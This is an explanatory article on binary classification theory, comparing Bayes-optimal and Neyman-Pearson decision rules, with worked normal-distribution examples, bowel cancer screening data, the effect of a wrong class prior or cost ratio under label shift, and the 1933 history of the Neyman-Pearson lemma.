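# Neyman-Pearson and Bayes-optimal classification, and what a wrong class prior does to the errors

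## Two classes, two kinds of error, and the class prior

Binary classification is the problem of deciding which of two classes an observation came from. In the classical version, the statistician already knows how observations vary within each class. There are two standard solutions. The Bayes rule has the lowest average loss from errors, but computing it requires a figure for how common each class is. The Neyman-Pearson rule, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, doesn't need that figure. It keeps one kind of error under a chosen cap and makes the other as rare as the cap allows. In practice, the figure for the Bayes rule is often a guess or comes from another hospital or another year, and a wrong figure puts the rule's boundary in the wrong place.

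### A stool test as a decision rule

The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures how much blood a stool sample contains, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram. Bowel cancer screening programmes post people a kit and invite everyone whose result is above a cutoff for further tests, usually a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera.

A decision rule divides the observation space, the set of all values an observation could take, into two regions. It assigns class 1 to observations in one region and class 0 to observations in the other. *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses* (Dudley, 2003) defines a test as such a region. For FIT, the two regions are the readings above and below the cutoff. The definition would also hold for X-ray images, where the regions would be two enormous sets of images with no simple border.

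Countries use very different cutoffs for the fecal immunochemical test (FIT). Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs*, applied the cutoffs used in 30 countries to the same 7,398 people in Germany. Everyone in the study had a colonoscopy, whatever their FIT result. Most screening studies give colonoscopies only to people who test positive, so they cannot count the cases the test missed. Let class 1 be the people with advanced neoplasia, meaning cancer or an advanced precancerous lesion, and class 0 everyone else. The false-positive rate is the share of class 0 that the rule calls class 1. The false-negative rate is the share of class 1 that it calls class 0.

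| Cutoff | One place that uses it | Share called class 1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Flanders | 17.6% | 13.7% | 51.1% |
| 20 | Australia | 8.8% | 5.7% | 66.4% |
| 80 | Scotland | 3.7% | 1.7% | 80.3% |
| 120 | Northern Ireland | 2.6% | 1.1% | 85.0% |

The last column makes FIT look worse at detecting cancer than it is, because precancerous lesions make up most of class 1 and FIT misses more than half of them at every cutoff in the table. Of the 54 cancers, FIT missed one at a cutoff of 8.5 and 24 at a cutoff of 120.

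Each field has its own names for these rates. Statisticians call a false positive a type I error, a false negative a type II error, and the share of class 1 that a rule detects its power. Doctors call power "sensitivity" and one minus the false-positive rate "specificity". In machine learning, power is called recall. In perception experiments, power is the hit rate and a false positive is a false alarm (Landy, *Signal Detection Theory*).

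Raising the cutoff lowers one error rate and raises the other, so we can't tell from the table alone which row is best. England is now lowering its cutoff from 120 to 80, in a rollout due to finish by March 2028. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) gives the forecast behind the decision as 36% more positive results each year in the short term, with 663 more cancers found. To judge whether that is a good exchange, we also need to know how harmful each kind of error is and how common each class is.

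Write c0 for the cost of a false positive and c1 for the cost of a false negative, and let correct answers cost nothing. The costs can be very unequal. Dudley sets his students an exercise about a disease in which a false alarm costs $500 and a miss costs $600,000. The class prior, π, is the probability that a case belongs to class 1 before anyone has seen the observation. In the German study 824 of the 7,398 people had advanced neoplasia, so π was 11.1%. The expected cost per person is then

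expected cost = (1 − π) × c0 × (false-positive rate) + π × c1 × (false-negative rate).

Lockhart (2001), in *Hypothesis Testing and Decision Theory*, gives the same sum under its usual name in statistics, the Bayes risk.

With both costs set to 1, the German figures give an expected cost of 0.18 at the lowest cutoff and 0.10 at the highest, so the strict rule is better. If a miss has ten times the cost of a false alarm, the expected costs for the same test and people become 0.69 and 0.96, and the lenient rule is better.

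### The running example

FIT readings follow no tidy formula. For working things out exactly it is easier to have two bell curves. Let observations from class 0 follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and observations from class 1 a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. These are the class-conditional distributions, p0 and p1: each describes how observations vary within one class, and neither contains any information about how common that class is. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) works with the same pair, except that it leaves the distance between the means open. (It also uses the symbols p0 and p1 for the priors, which can trip up a reader who moves between the two.)

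The rule assigns an observation x to class 1 when x is greater than a cutoff t. Two functions give its error rates. Q(t) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is above t. Φ(t) is the probability that the draw is below t, so Q(t) + Φ(t) = 1.

A class 0 observation is a standard normal draw, so the false-positive rate is Q(t). A class 1 observation is a standard normal draw plus 2. It falls below t when the draw falls below t − 2, so the false-negative rate is Φ(t − 2). At t = 1, halfway between the means, both rates are about 15.9%. Raising the cutoff to 1.5 lowers the false-positive rate to 6.7% and increases the false-negative rate to 30.9%.

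These error rates depend on how far apart the curves are relative to their width. Here the distance is two standard deviations, so the classes overlap enough that the position of the boundary matters a good deal. In an example from Dudley, the distance is five standard deviations, and the midpoint cutoff gives error rates of about 0.6% each.

The likelihood ratio, p1(x) divided by p0(x), is how many times more likely the observation is under class 1 than under class 0. For the two bell curves, the constants cancel and the ratio is e^(x²/2 − (x − 2)²/2), which simplifies to e^(2x − 2). At x = 1 the ratio is 1, so the observation is equally likely under both classes. At x = 2 it is about 7.4, and at x = 0 about 0.14. Because the ratio increases with x, a cutoff t on the observation is the same rule as a threshold of e^(2t − 2) on the likelihood ratio. Below, "threshold" always refers to the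 likelihood ratio, and "cutoff" to the observation or a classifier's score.

The posterior is the probability of class 1 once the observation is in. Bayes' theorem gives it most simply in terms of odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π).

At x = 1.5, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7. If the classes are equally common, the posterior probability of class 1 is 73%. If only one case in ten belongs to class 1, it is 23%, so the other class is now more probable even though the evidence is the same.

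### What belongs to the rule and what to the population

Much confusion about classifiers comes from mixing up quantities that depend on the prior with quantities that do not. For fixed decision regions, the two error rates do not depend on the prior. Each is a share of one class, so the size of the other class does not affect it. The false-positive rate is determined by p0 and the false-negative rate by p1.

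The prior depends on who is tested, not on the test. In the German study, 13.6% of the men and 8.8% of the women had advanced neoplasia, and 0.7% of all participants had cancer. D'Souza, Georgiou Delisle and colleagues (2020), in *Faecal immunochemical test is superior to symptoms in predicting pathology*, found cancer in 3.3% of 9,822 English patients whose doctors had referred them urgently because of bowel symptoms. For people with symptoms, NICE's guidance in England, *Quantitative faecal immunochemical testing to guide colorectal cancer pathway referral*, has a cutoff of 10, far below the 80 or 120 used in British screening. A more common disease does call for a lower cutoff, other things being equal, but Ola and colleagues point out that screening cutoffs also reflect how many colonoscopies a country can carry out.

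Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, depends on both the rule and the prior. It equals one minus the expected cost when both errors have a cost of 1. In the study by D'Souza and colleagues, FIT with a cutoff of 10 caught 90.9% of the cancers and correctly cleared 83.5% of the other patients, which works out to an accuracy of 83.8%. A rule that told every patient they had no cancer would have had an accuracy of 96.7%, because 96.7% of them had none. Few people would want to use that rule, because few think a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary colonoscopy.

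Precision is the share of positive calls that are right. Doctors call it the positive predictive value. In symbols it is

precision = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Precision is the average posterior over everyone the rule assigns to class 1, so it is easy to confuse with a single person's posterior. Someone whose reading barely clears the cutoff has a posterior below that average, and someone with a very high reading has one above it.

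These measures can give very different impressions of the same classifier. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 11 teams built systems to spot early cancerous change in images of the oesophagus. On its own validation images, one team had an accuracy of 97.25%, a recall of 66% and a precision of 78%. Those figures correspond to finding 21 of 32 abnormal images, with 6 false alarms among 587 normal ones. Answering "normal" every time would have given an accuracy of 94.8%. Precision, like accuracy, depends on how common abnormal images are. At the contest's target rate of one abnormal image per hundred normal ones, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 39%.

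Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured this kind of drift on a larger scale. They trained neural networks for 30 medical image tasks and tested them first on sets with equal class frequencies, then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy changed by as much as 18 percentage points. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers within each class and so does not depend on the prior, remained reliable.

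### Label shift

Godau and colleagues imposed label shift on their test sets. Label shift changes the class proportions, and therefore π, but leaves the class-conditional distributions p0 and p1 unchanged. Medical papers often call it prevalence shift. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes the observations as a mixture of the two class-conditional distributions in which only the proportions change.

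Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate label shift with an imaginary clinic. In August, a classifier is trained on chest X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. The following January, the classifier predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The illness has become more common, but an infected lung looks much the same on an X-ray as it did before. The label shift assumption is most plausible when the class causes the observation, as diseases cause symptoms (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Lipton and colleagues also prove that under label shift, the outputs of a fixed rule keep the same distribution within each class, so its two error rates do not change.

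Unlike a change in the prior, a change in the classes themselves alters p0 or p1, and so changes the error rates even at a fixed cutoff. The two FIT studies differ in their classes as well as their priors. In the study by D'Souza and colleagues, 427 of the cancer-free patients had inflammatory bowel disease, and more than half of those tested positive at a cutoff of 10. Ola and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of that disease.

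Researchers also distinguish label shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of observations changes but the posterior for any given observation does not. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) states both assumptions. Under label shift the posterior must change, because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a patient with a cough is much more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than in an ordinary month.

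In January, the clinic's rule has the same error rates as in August, but the clinic is applying it to a population it wasn't designed for. The two bell curves show why that might matter. With equal costs of 1, the cutoff t = 1 has an expected cost of 0.159 whatever the prior, because its two error rates are equal. The cutoff t = 1.5 has a higher expected cost, 0.188, when the classes are equally common, but a much lower one, 0.091, when class 1 makes up a tenth of cases. Neither cutoff is therefore better for every population. The remaining questions are which boundary is best for a given prior and given costs, and how much the expected cost rises when the boundary was chosen for the wrong prior.

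## The decision rule that minimises expected cost

For a given prior and given costs, we can find the best boundary by choosing the best answer for each possible observation separately. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell, with as few mistakes as possible. For each number of rings, we count the males and females and answer with the larger group. In the book's data, the answer is "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. The answer for snails with seven rings doesn't affect the mistakes among snails with nine, so choosing the best answer for each number also gives the best rule overall.

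The Bayes rule does the same with probabilities instead of counts and allows the two errors to have different costs. A friend published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1763, after Bayes's death. *The Bayes Decision Rule*, an online text from TU Berlin, traces the practice of judging rules by their expected loss to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s and 1950s.

### Choosing an answer at each observation

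We now write each cost with two indices, because correct answers will soon have costs too. Let c10 be the cost of answering class 1 when the truth is class 0 (a false positive, previously c0), and let c01 be the cost of answering class 0 when the truth is class 1 (a false negative, previously c1). Let q be the posterior probability of class 1 given the observation x.

If the rule answers class 1 at x, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × c10. If it answers class 0, the expected cost is q × c01. Class 1 is the cheaper answer when

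q / (1 − q) > c10 / c01.

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the likelihood ratio times π / (1 − π). Moving the prior odds to the right gives the Bayes rule in its usual form: answer class 1 when

p1(x) / p0(x) > (1 − π) c10 / (π c01).

The right side is the threshold. It doesn't contain x, so a single number settles the answer for every observation.

Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, derives the same rule without using posteriors. He writes the expected cost as two integrals, one over each decision region. A point x adds (1 − π) c10 p0(x) to the cost if we put it in the region for class 1, and π c01 p1(x) if we put it in the region for class 0. Each point must go in one of the two regions, so the total is lowest when each goes where it adds less. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the regions, so no other choice of regions has a lower expected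 cost. Lockhart also allows randomised rules, which toss a weighted coin at some observations. These can't lower the expected cost either, because the expected cost of a coin toss between two answers lies between the expected costs of those answers.

With equal costs, the Bayes rule is the maximum a posteriori rule, which picks the class that is more probable given the observation. If the classes are also equally common, the threshold is 1 and the rule becomes the maximum likelihood rule, which picks the class under which the observation is more likely.

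### The same rule as a cutoff on the posterior

Solving the first inequality for q gives another version of the rule: answer class 1 when

q > c10 / (c10 + c01).

The prior does not appear in this formula because q already includes it. In the running example, the posterior at x = 1.5 fell from 73% to 23% when class 1 went from half of all cases to a tenth. With equal costs, the cutoff is 50% for both priors, so the answer changes from class 1 to class 0. A posterior computed from the wrong prior can therefore produce wrong answers even when the cutoff is correct.

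Unequal costs can put the cutoff far from 50%. In an example from *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, lecture slides from LMU Munich, a bank loses 1,000 if it lends to someone who defaults and 10 if it turns away someone who would have repaid. The cutoff is 10/1,010, so the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above about 1%. Most of the people it refuses may well have repaid. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be best to act as if one class were true even when the other is more probable.

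Elkan advises using a classifier to estimate posteriors and then applying the cutoff to them. The resulting decisions are only as good as the estimates. He notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the measurements as independent within each class, usually rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so for them he suggests finding a cutoff by trial.

### Costs for correct answers

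A correct answer can also have a cost, or bring a gain, which we can write as a negative cost. Let c00 be the cost of correctly answering class 0 and c11 that of correctly answering class 1. The same comparison then gives the threshold

(1 − π)(c10 − c00) / (π (c01 − c11)),

and the cutoff on the posterior becomes (c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11). Each difference is the extra cost of a wrong answer over a right one, for cases of one class.

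Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card purchase. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20, since it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate purchase earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the formula implies that the bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the probability of fraud is above 40%. The cutoff is 15% for a $100 purchase and just under 4% for a $1,000 purchase.

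Elkan calls a table of costs reasonable if, for each class, a wrong answer costs more than a right one, that is, if c10 > c00 and c01 > c11. If only the first condition fails, answering class 1 is never the worse choice, so the best rule answers class 1 whatever the observation. If only the second fails, the best rule always answers class 0. Elkan leaves the case where both fail to the reader. In that case the inequality reverses, and the best rule answers class 1 when class 1 is improbable, as if the labels were swapped.

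A cost table can violate these conditions without looking obviously wrong. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* gives an example in which cases of the first class cost 0 if classified correctly and 1 if not, while cases of the second class cost 0.5 if classified correctly and 0.4 if not. Predicting the first class then has the lower cost whichever class is true.

Multiplying all four costs by the same positive number changes the currency, and adding the same amount to all four changes the baseline. Neither affects the decisions. Elkan shows that this leaves two free numbers in the table, and that the decisions depend on only one number, the cutoff on the posterior.

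A subtler problem is measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A widely used dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. Elkan objects that refusing any applicant leaves the bank's money unchanged, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. The 1 is a missed profit, which should instead be counted as a gain of 1 from lending to someone who repays. He compares two hypothetical banks with four customers each. One bank has a customer in each of the four cases and loses 4 overall, while the other lends to four people who all repay and gains 4. The difference between the banks is 8, but the published costs give a difference of 6.

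The mistake doesn't change who should get a loan. With either table, the bank should refuse when the chance of default is above one in six. But the published table adds a cost of 1 for every good payer, so it distorts comparisons between populations with different shares of good payers.

### A wrong prior and a wrong cost ratio move the boundary alike

When correct answers have zero cost, the threshold is the product of (1 − π)/π, the odds against class 1, and the cost ratio c10/c01. Only this product affects the decisions, so an error in the prior can cancel an error in the cost ratio that moves the threshold the other way. If class 1 makes up a tenth of cases but someone assumes it makes up half, the threshold is a ninth of what it should be. Overstating the cost of a miss ninefold, with the right prior, would have the same effect.

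On the log scale, the two simply add:

ln(threshold) = ln((1 − π)/π) + ln(c10/c01).

*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) gives the error rates for two normal distributions in terms of this sum, which we call L. In the running example, the false-positive rate is Q(1 + L/2) and the false-negative rate is Q(1 − L/2). Both rates depend on the prior and the costs only through L.

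The needle-in-a-haystack example in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* has an extreme prior and extreme costs. Class 1 has a prior of one in a million, a false alarm costs 100, and a correct detection earns 1,000,000, which gives a threshold of about 100. With equal costs, a prior of one in a hundred gives a threshold of 99, so the two problems have almost the same solution even though class 1 is ten thousand times rarer in the first.

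When one class is rare, practitioners often set the cost of missing it to the number of common cases divided by the number of rare ones, which the LMU slides list as a standard heuristic. This cost ratio cancels the prior odds, so the threshold becomes 1 and the rule treats the classes as equally common. That is the right rule if a miss really is that many times worse than a false alarm. Otherwise, the heuristic has the same effect as a wrong prior.

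Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, combine the prior and the costs into one number, π c01 / (π c01 + (1 − π) c10), which they call the probability cost. It equals π when the two errors cost the same and takes the place of π when they don't. They plot a classifier's expected cost, as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong, against the probability cost. The plot doesn't show the absolute expected cost, because doubling both error costs doubles the expected cost but leaves the probability cost unchanged.

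### The running example

With equal costs, the rule for the two bell curves answers class 1 when their likelihood ratio, e^(2x − 2), exceeds (1 − π)/π. Taking logs and solving for x gives the cutoff

t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/π).

| π | Cutoff | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Share of all cases wrong | Share wrong if the answer is always class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 50% |
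| 0.1 | 2.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90.3% | 0.95% | 1% |

At π = 0.1 the cutoff is above 2, the mean of class 1, so the rule assigns a typical class 1 case to class 0. At π = 0.01 the rule makes only slightly fewer mistakes than assigning every case to class 0. Among 10,000 cases, 100 belong to class 1. The rule misses about 90 of them and raises about 5 false alarms, so it makes about 95 mistakes instead of 100.

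This depends on the costs. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold at π = 0.01 is 1 and the cutoff returns to 1.00. Measured in units of one false alarm's cost, the expected cost is 0.31 per case, compared with 0.99 for always answering class 0.

It also depends on how far apart the classes are. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance s apart, the cutoff is s/2 + σ² ln(threshold)/s, measured from the mean of class 0. The prior moves the cutoff less when s is larger. When π falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the cutoff in the running example rises by 2.30. In Dudley's example, where the means are five standard deviations apart, it would rise by only 0.92 standard deviations, and the rule would get 0.09% of cases wrong at π = 0.01.

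The Bayes rule is never worse than a constant answer, because it minimises expected cost over all rules, including constant ones. A classifier built for other conditions, or learned from data, can be worse. Drummond and Holte roughly reproduced part of a published comparison of learning methods on sonar data. The decision trees trained with duplicated cases beat both constant answers only when the probability cost was between 0.28 and 0.75. At two of the four cost ratios in the comparison, 5:1 and 10:1, a constant answer would have had a lower expected cost than these trees.

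### The shape of the boundary

With several measurements per case, the boundary is generally a curve or surface instead of a single point. *Bayes with Gaussian Distribution* (2020), a University of Minnesota course handout, uses the log of the posterior odds, which is zero on the boundary when the costs are equal. If each class has a normal distribution, this log is quadratic in the measurements. The squared terms come from the covariance matrices, which describe how much each measurement varies within a class and how the measurements vary together.

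If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the squared terms cancel. With means μ0 and μ1, the log of the likelihood ratio is

(μ1 − μ0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − (μ0 + μ1)/2),

which is linear in x. The boundary is therefore a hyperplane: a straight line for two measurements, a flat plane for three. The prior and the costs affect only the number we compare this expression with, so a change in either moves the hyperplane parallel to itself.

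For example, if the running example gains a second measurement, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes and a correlation of 0.5 with the first, the boundary under equal priors and costs is the line where the first measurement equals 1 plus half the second. At π = 0.1, the constant rises from 1 to 1.82 and the slope stays the same. The second measurement is useful even though its distribution is the same in both classes, because it carries information about the noise in the first. The correlation also tilts the boundary so that it isn't perpendicular to the line joining the means, as Chang notes in lecture slides from Columbia University.

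If the covariance matrices differ, the squared terms remain and the boundary is quadratic. Chang lists spheres, ellipsoids, paraboloids and pairs of hyperplanes among the possible shapes. Changing the prior can then make a decision region grow, shrink or disappear.

Suppose a single measurement x is normal with mean 0 in both classes, with variance 1 in class 0 and variance 4 in class 1. The likelihood ratio of class 1 to class 0 is ½ e^(3x²/8). Observations far from 0 in either direction favour class 1, so the region for class 0 is an interval around 0. With equal error costs, this interval runs from −2.78 to 2.78 when the prior probability π of class 1 is 0.1, from −1.36 to 1.36 when π = 0.5, and from −0.88 to 0.88 when π = 0.6.

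The likelihood ratio is lowest at x = 0, where it is ½. Once π is above 2/3, the threshold (1 − π)/π is below ½, so the interval disappears and the Bayes rule always answers class 1, even though the costs are reasonable by Elkan's conditions. The observation still changes the posterior, but class 1 remains more probable even at x = 0, the strongest evidence for class 0. The likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so however rare class 1 is, the rule will still answer class 1 if the observation is extreme enough. With equally common classes, the interval disappears once a miss costs more than twice as much as a false alarm.

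## The Neyman-Pearson rule: cap one error rate and minimise the other

The Neyman-Pearson rule has the highest power of all rules whose false-positive rate is at most a chosen cap, α. Unlike the Bayes rule, it requires no class prior or misclassification losses.

We can guess the optimal rule's form by looking at what each observation contributes. Answering class 1 at an observation x adds p0(x) to the error rate capped at α and p1(x) to the power, so the likelihood ratio p1(x)/p0(x) is the power gained per unit of error. This suggests answering class 1 at the observations with the highest likelihood ratios and working down until the error rate reaches α. The Neyman-Pearson lemma proves that no other rule within the cap has more power. Statisticians often call it the fundamental lemma of their subject, according to Nikulin's encyclopaedia entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma*.

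### The lemma and its proof

In the lemma, a rule may classify some observations by the toss of a weighted coin. The lemma has three parts, which hold for any α strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Existence: there are a threshold k and a probability γ such that the following rule has a false-positive rate of exactly α. Answer class 1 if the likelihood ratio is above k, class 0 if it is below k, and class 1 with probability γ if it equals k.
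2. Sufficiency: no rule with a false-positive rate of α or less has higher power than a rule of this form.
3. Near-uniqueness: any rule that matches its power under the same cap gives the same answers wherever the likelihood ratio differs from k. The only possible exceptions are observations that together have probability zero in both classes.

The existence proof starts with a very high threshold on the likelihood ratio and lowers it, so the share of class 0 cases above the threshold grows. That share either reaches α exactly or jumps past it at some value k, because a positive share of class 0 cases have a likelihood ratio of exactly k. If it jumps, the rule assigns only a fraction γ of the cases at k to class 1. Dudley sets γ to the difference between α and the share above k, divided by the share at k, which makes the false-positive rate exactly α.

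The proof of sufficiency is an exchange argument, which Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave for rules without coin tosses. They wrote about hypotheses instead of classes, and their "hypothesis tested" plays the part of class 0. Let A be the region where the likelihood-ratio rule answers class 1, and B the region where some competitor does. Both rules give the same answer where A and B overlap, so only the remainders matter: "A only" and "B only". Write P0 and P1 for the probability of a region in each class. Then

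P1(A only) ≥ k × P0(A only) ≥ k × P0(B only) ≥ P1(B only).

The first inequality holds because every observation in A has a likelihood ratio of at least k. The middle one holds because A's capped error rate equals the cap and B's can't exceed it, and removing the overlap subtracts the same amount from both. The last holds because observations outside A have likelihood ratios of at most k. Adding the overlap back to both ends shows that A has at least as much power as B.

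With coin tosses, let r(x) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio rule answers class 1 at x, and s(x) the competitor's. The product

(r(x) − s(x)) × (p1(x) − k p0(x))

is never negative. Where the second bracket is positive, r(x) is 1 and s(x) can't exceed it. Where the second bracket is negative, r(x) is 0 and s(x) can't be lower. Adding up the product over all observations gives the difference in power minus k times the difference in false-positive rates. This total is at least zero, and the likelihood-ratio rule's false-positive rate is at least as high as the competitor's, so its power must be too. If the two powers are equal, the total can only be zero. Every product is then zero, apart from observations of probability zero, so the two rules agree wherever the likelihood ratio isn't k. That proves near-uniqueness.

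In the running example, the rule is again a cutoff, t. For α = 0.05 we need Q(t) = 0.05, which gives t = 1.645. The power is Q(1.645 − 2), or about 63.9%. Lowering α to 0.01 raises the cutoff to 2.33 and reduces the power to 37.2%.

Another natural rule assigns x to class 1 whenever it is more than 1.96 away from 0 in either direction. Its false-positive rate is also 5%, but its power is only 51.6%. Unlike the Neyman-Pearson rule, it excludes the range between 1.645 and 1.96, which contains 2.5% of class 0 and 12.3% of class 1. It instead includes the range below −1.96, which contains the same 2.5% of class 0 but only 0.004% of class 1.

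Some tests that statisticians were probably already using were also wasteful, though less obviously. Neyman and Pearson considered five observations from a normal distribution with a known mean, and asked whether its standard deviation was a stated value or larger. The best rule measures the spread around the known mean. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one and the cap is 1%, this rule misses the difference 42% of the time, while a rule that measures the spread around the sample average misses it 49% of the time.

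The lemma also holds with the classes swapped, so someone has to choose which error to cap. Neyman's *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) recommends capping the error that is more important to avoid, and notes that this can depend on the researcher's own attitudes. A doctor who fears missed cancers more than needless colonoscopies would cap the false-negative rate. In the running example, capping that rate at 5% puts the cutoff at 0.355 and gives a false-positive rate of 36.1%.

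### When the rule has to toss a coin

For the two bell curves, the coin never matters, because the likelihood ratio has probability zero of equalling k exactly. It matters when observations come in lumps. Suppose a test has three possible results:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in class 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability in class 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/3 | 5 | 15 |

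With α = 0.05, answering class 1 on every high result uses 0.02 of the allowed error rate and leaves 0.03. Answering class 1 on every middle result would add 0.08, so the rule does this for only 3/8 of them, chosen at random. Its power is 0.30 + 3/8 × 0.40 = 0.45. Without randomising, the best rule under the cap answers class 1 only on high results and has a power of 0.30.

Besides reducing power, banning the coin can produce a best rule that doesn't follow the strength of the evidence. If we raise the cap to 0.08, the best rule without a coin assigns class 1 to the middle result and class 0 to the high one, although the high result is stronger evidence for class 1. The middle result alone just fits within the cap, but the two together exceed it. Dudley gives a more extreme example with a 5% cap. The only coin-free rule that meets this cap and ever assigns class 1 does so on a result 25 times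 more probable in class 0 than in class 1, and its power is 0.2%. With a coin, the power is 33%.

However, Dudley reports that people very rarely use randomised tests, because a scientist doesn't want a conclusion to depend on a random number unrelated to the experiment. Two patients with the same middle result could get different answers. Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, points out that this dislike is awkward for anyone who judges tests only by their long-run error rates, since randomising can improve those rates. Someone who wants to learn about the case at hand has a better reason not to randomise, because the coin carries no information about that case.

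The usual way to avoid the coin is to choose a cap that a likelihood-ratio rule can meet exactly without one. Here such rules have false-positive rates of 0.02 and 0.10, with powers of 0.30 and 0.70, so a coin is needed only because the cap was set at 0.05.

### What Neyman and Pearson argued in 1933

The first 1933 paper opens with a disagreement between two French mathematicians. Joseph Bertrand doubted that any test based on probability could reliably show whether stars that appear close together form a real group. Émile Borel thought such tests could work if the statistician chose the right feature of the data. Neyman and Pearson sided with Bertrand about any single hypothesis, arguing that no such test can by itself give valuable evidence that the hypothesis is true or false. They proposed instead to find rules of behaviour such that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too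 often wrong". For example, a rule might reject true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times and still reject false ones often enough to be useful.

Neyman and Pearson illustrated the balance between the two errors with an old problem from Laplace about how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and the ethical views of the time. They wrote that mathematics can be used to control and minimise the risks, but that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

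In *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference*, Pearson (1962) recalled that he and Neyman knew that inferences must use prior information and that decisions must take account of costs. He said they deliberately left a gap in the mathematics for personal judgement because they had concluded that people could rarely put firm numbers on either. The choice of α fills part of that gap. In the running example, setting α to 5% gives a likelihood-ratio threshold of 3.63, which is also the Bayes threshold for equal costs and a prior of about 22%.

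Neyman and Pearson did not recommend a standard α, as Lehmann (1993) points out in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*. The statistician R. A. Fisher had called 5% usual and convenient, and had published tables for 5% and 1%. Pearson later admitted that the idea of fixing one error rate in advance would not have come so readily without those tables.

In their second paper of 1933, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, Neyman and Pearson asked what a statistician can usefully say about a test regardless of the prior probabilities. According to Bartlett, in *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference*, this paper introduced the term "power". Neyman and Pearson also recognised that in some problems the analysis should include the economic consequences of a decision, and a footnote gives the inspection of mass-produced goods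 as an example.

When the two class distributions are known, the rule's two error rates do not depend on the class prior. So, for any prior, false positives make up at most α of all cases, and the overall error rate lies between the two error rates. Precision changes with the prior. The table shows all three for the running example with α = 0.05.

| π | False positives as a share of all cases | Share of all answers wrong | Precision |
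|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 20.6% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 8.1% | 58.7% |
| 0.01 | 4.95% | 5.3% | 11.4% |

The cap holds in every row, but at π = 0.01 almost nine in ten positive answers are false. The rule does not take this share into account, and someone who reads "5% false-positive rate" as "5% of positives are false" would be badly wrong there.

### The dispute over long-run error rates

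Neyman accepted this limitation. As Mayo describes his view, accepting a hypothesis means only choosing one action over another, and does not imply believing that the hypothesis is true. He called this inductive behaviour. Birnbaum (1977) describes the standard example, in which a lamp manufacturer tests a sample from each batch to decide whether to sell the batch. The manufacturer cares about how many bad batches are sold and how many good ones are held back over a year. Both numbers depend directly on the test's two error rates, and the manufacturer does not need to draw a conclusion about whether any particular batch is good.

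Fisher thought this approach suited factories and had little to do with science. He compared its followers to Russians who had learned to gear pure research to a five-year plan, and added that Americans too could confuse drawing correct conclusions with speeding up production. Pearson replied that some of his early ideas had come to him while he was looking over an experimental blackcurrant plot, and that he had only later noticed the parallel with factory inspection.

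The Bayesian objection is more fundamental, because it applies even when the error rates are exactly right. In the running example, with a 5% cap, the rule gives the same answer at x = 1.7 and at x = 4. If class 1 makes up a tenth of cases, the posterior probability of class 1 is 31% at x = 1.7 and 98% at x = 4. The statistician Berger gives a similar example, in which a sample mean lies either 2.3 or 2.9 standard errors from its hypothesised value. With α fixed at 5%, Neyman would report an error rate of 5% in both cases. Harold Jeffreys would start from even odds, with a conventional prior for the size of any effect, and report a probability of 28% or 11%, respectively, that the hypothesis is true.

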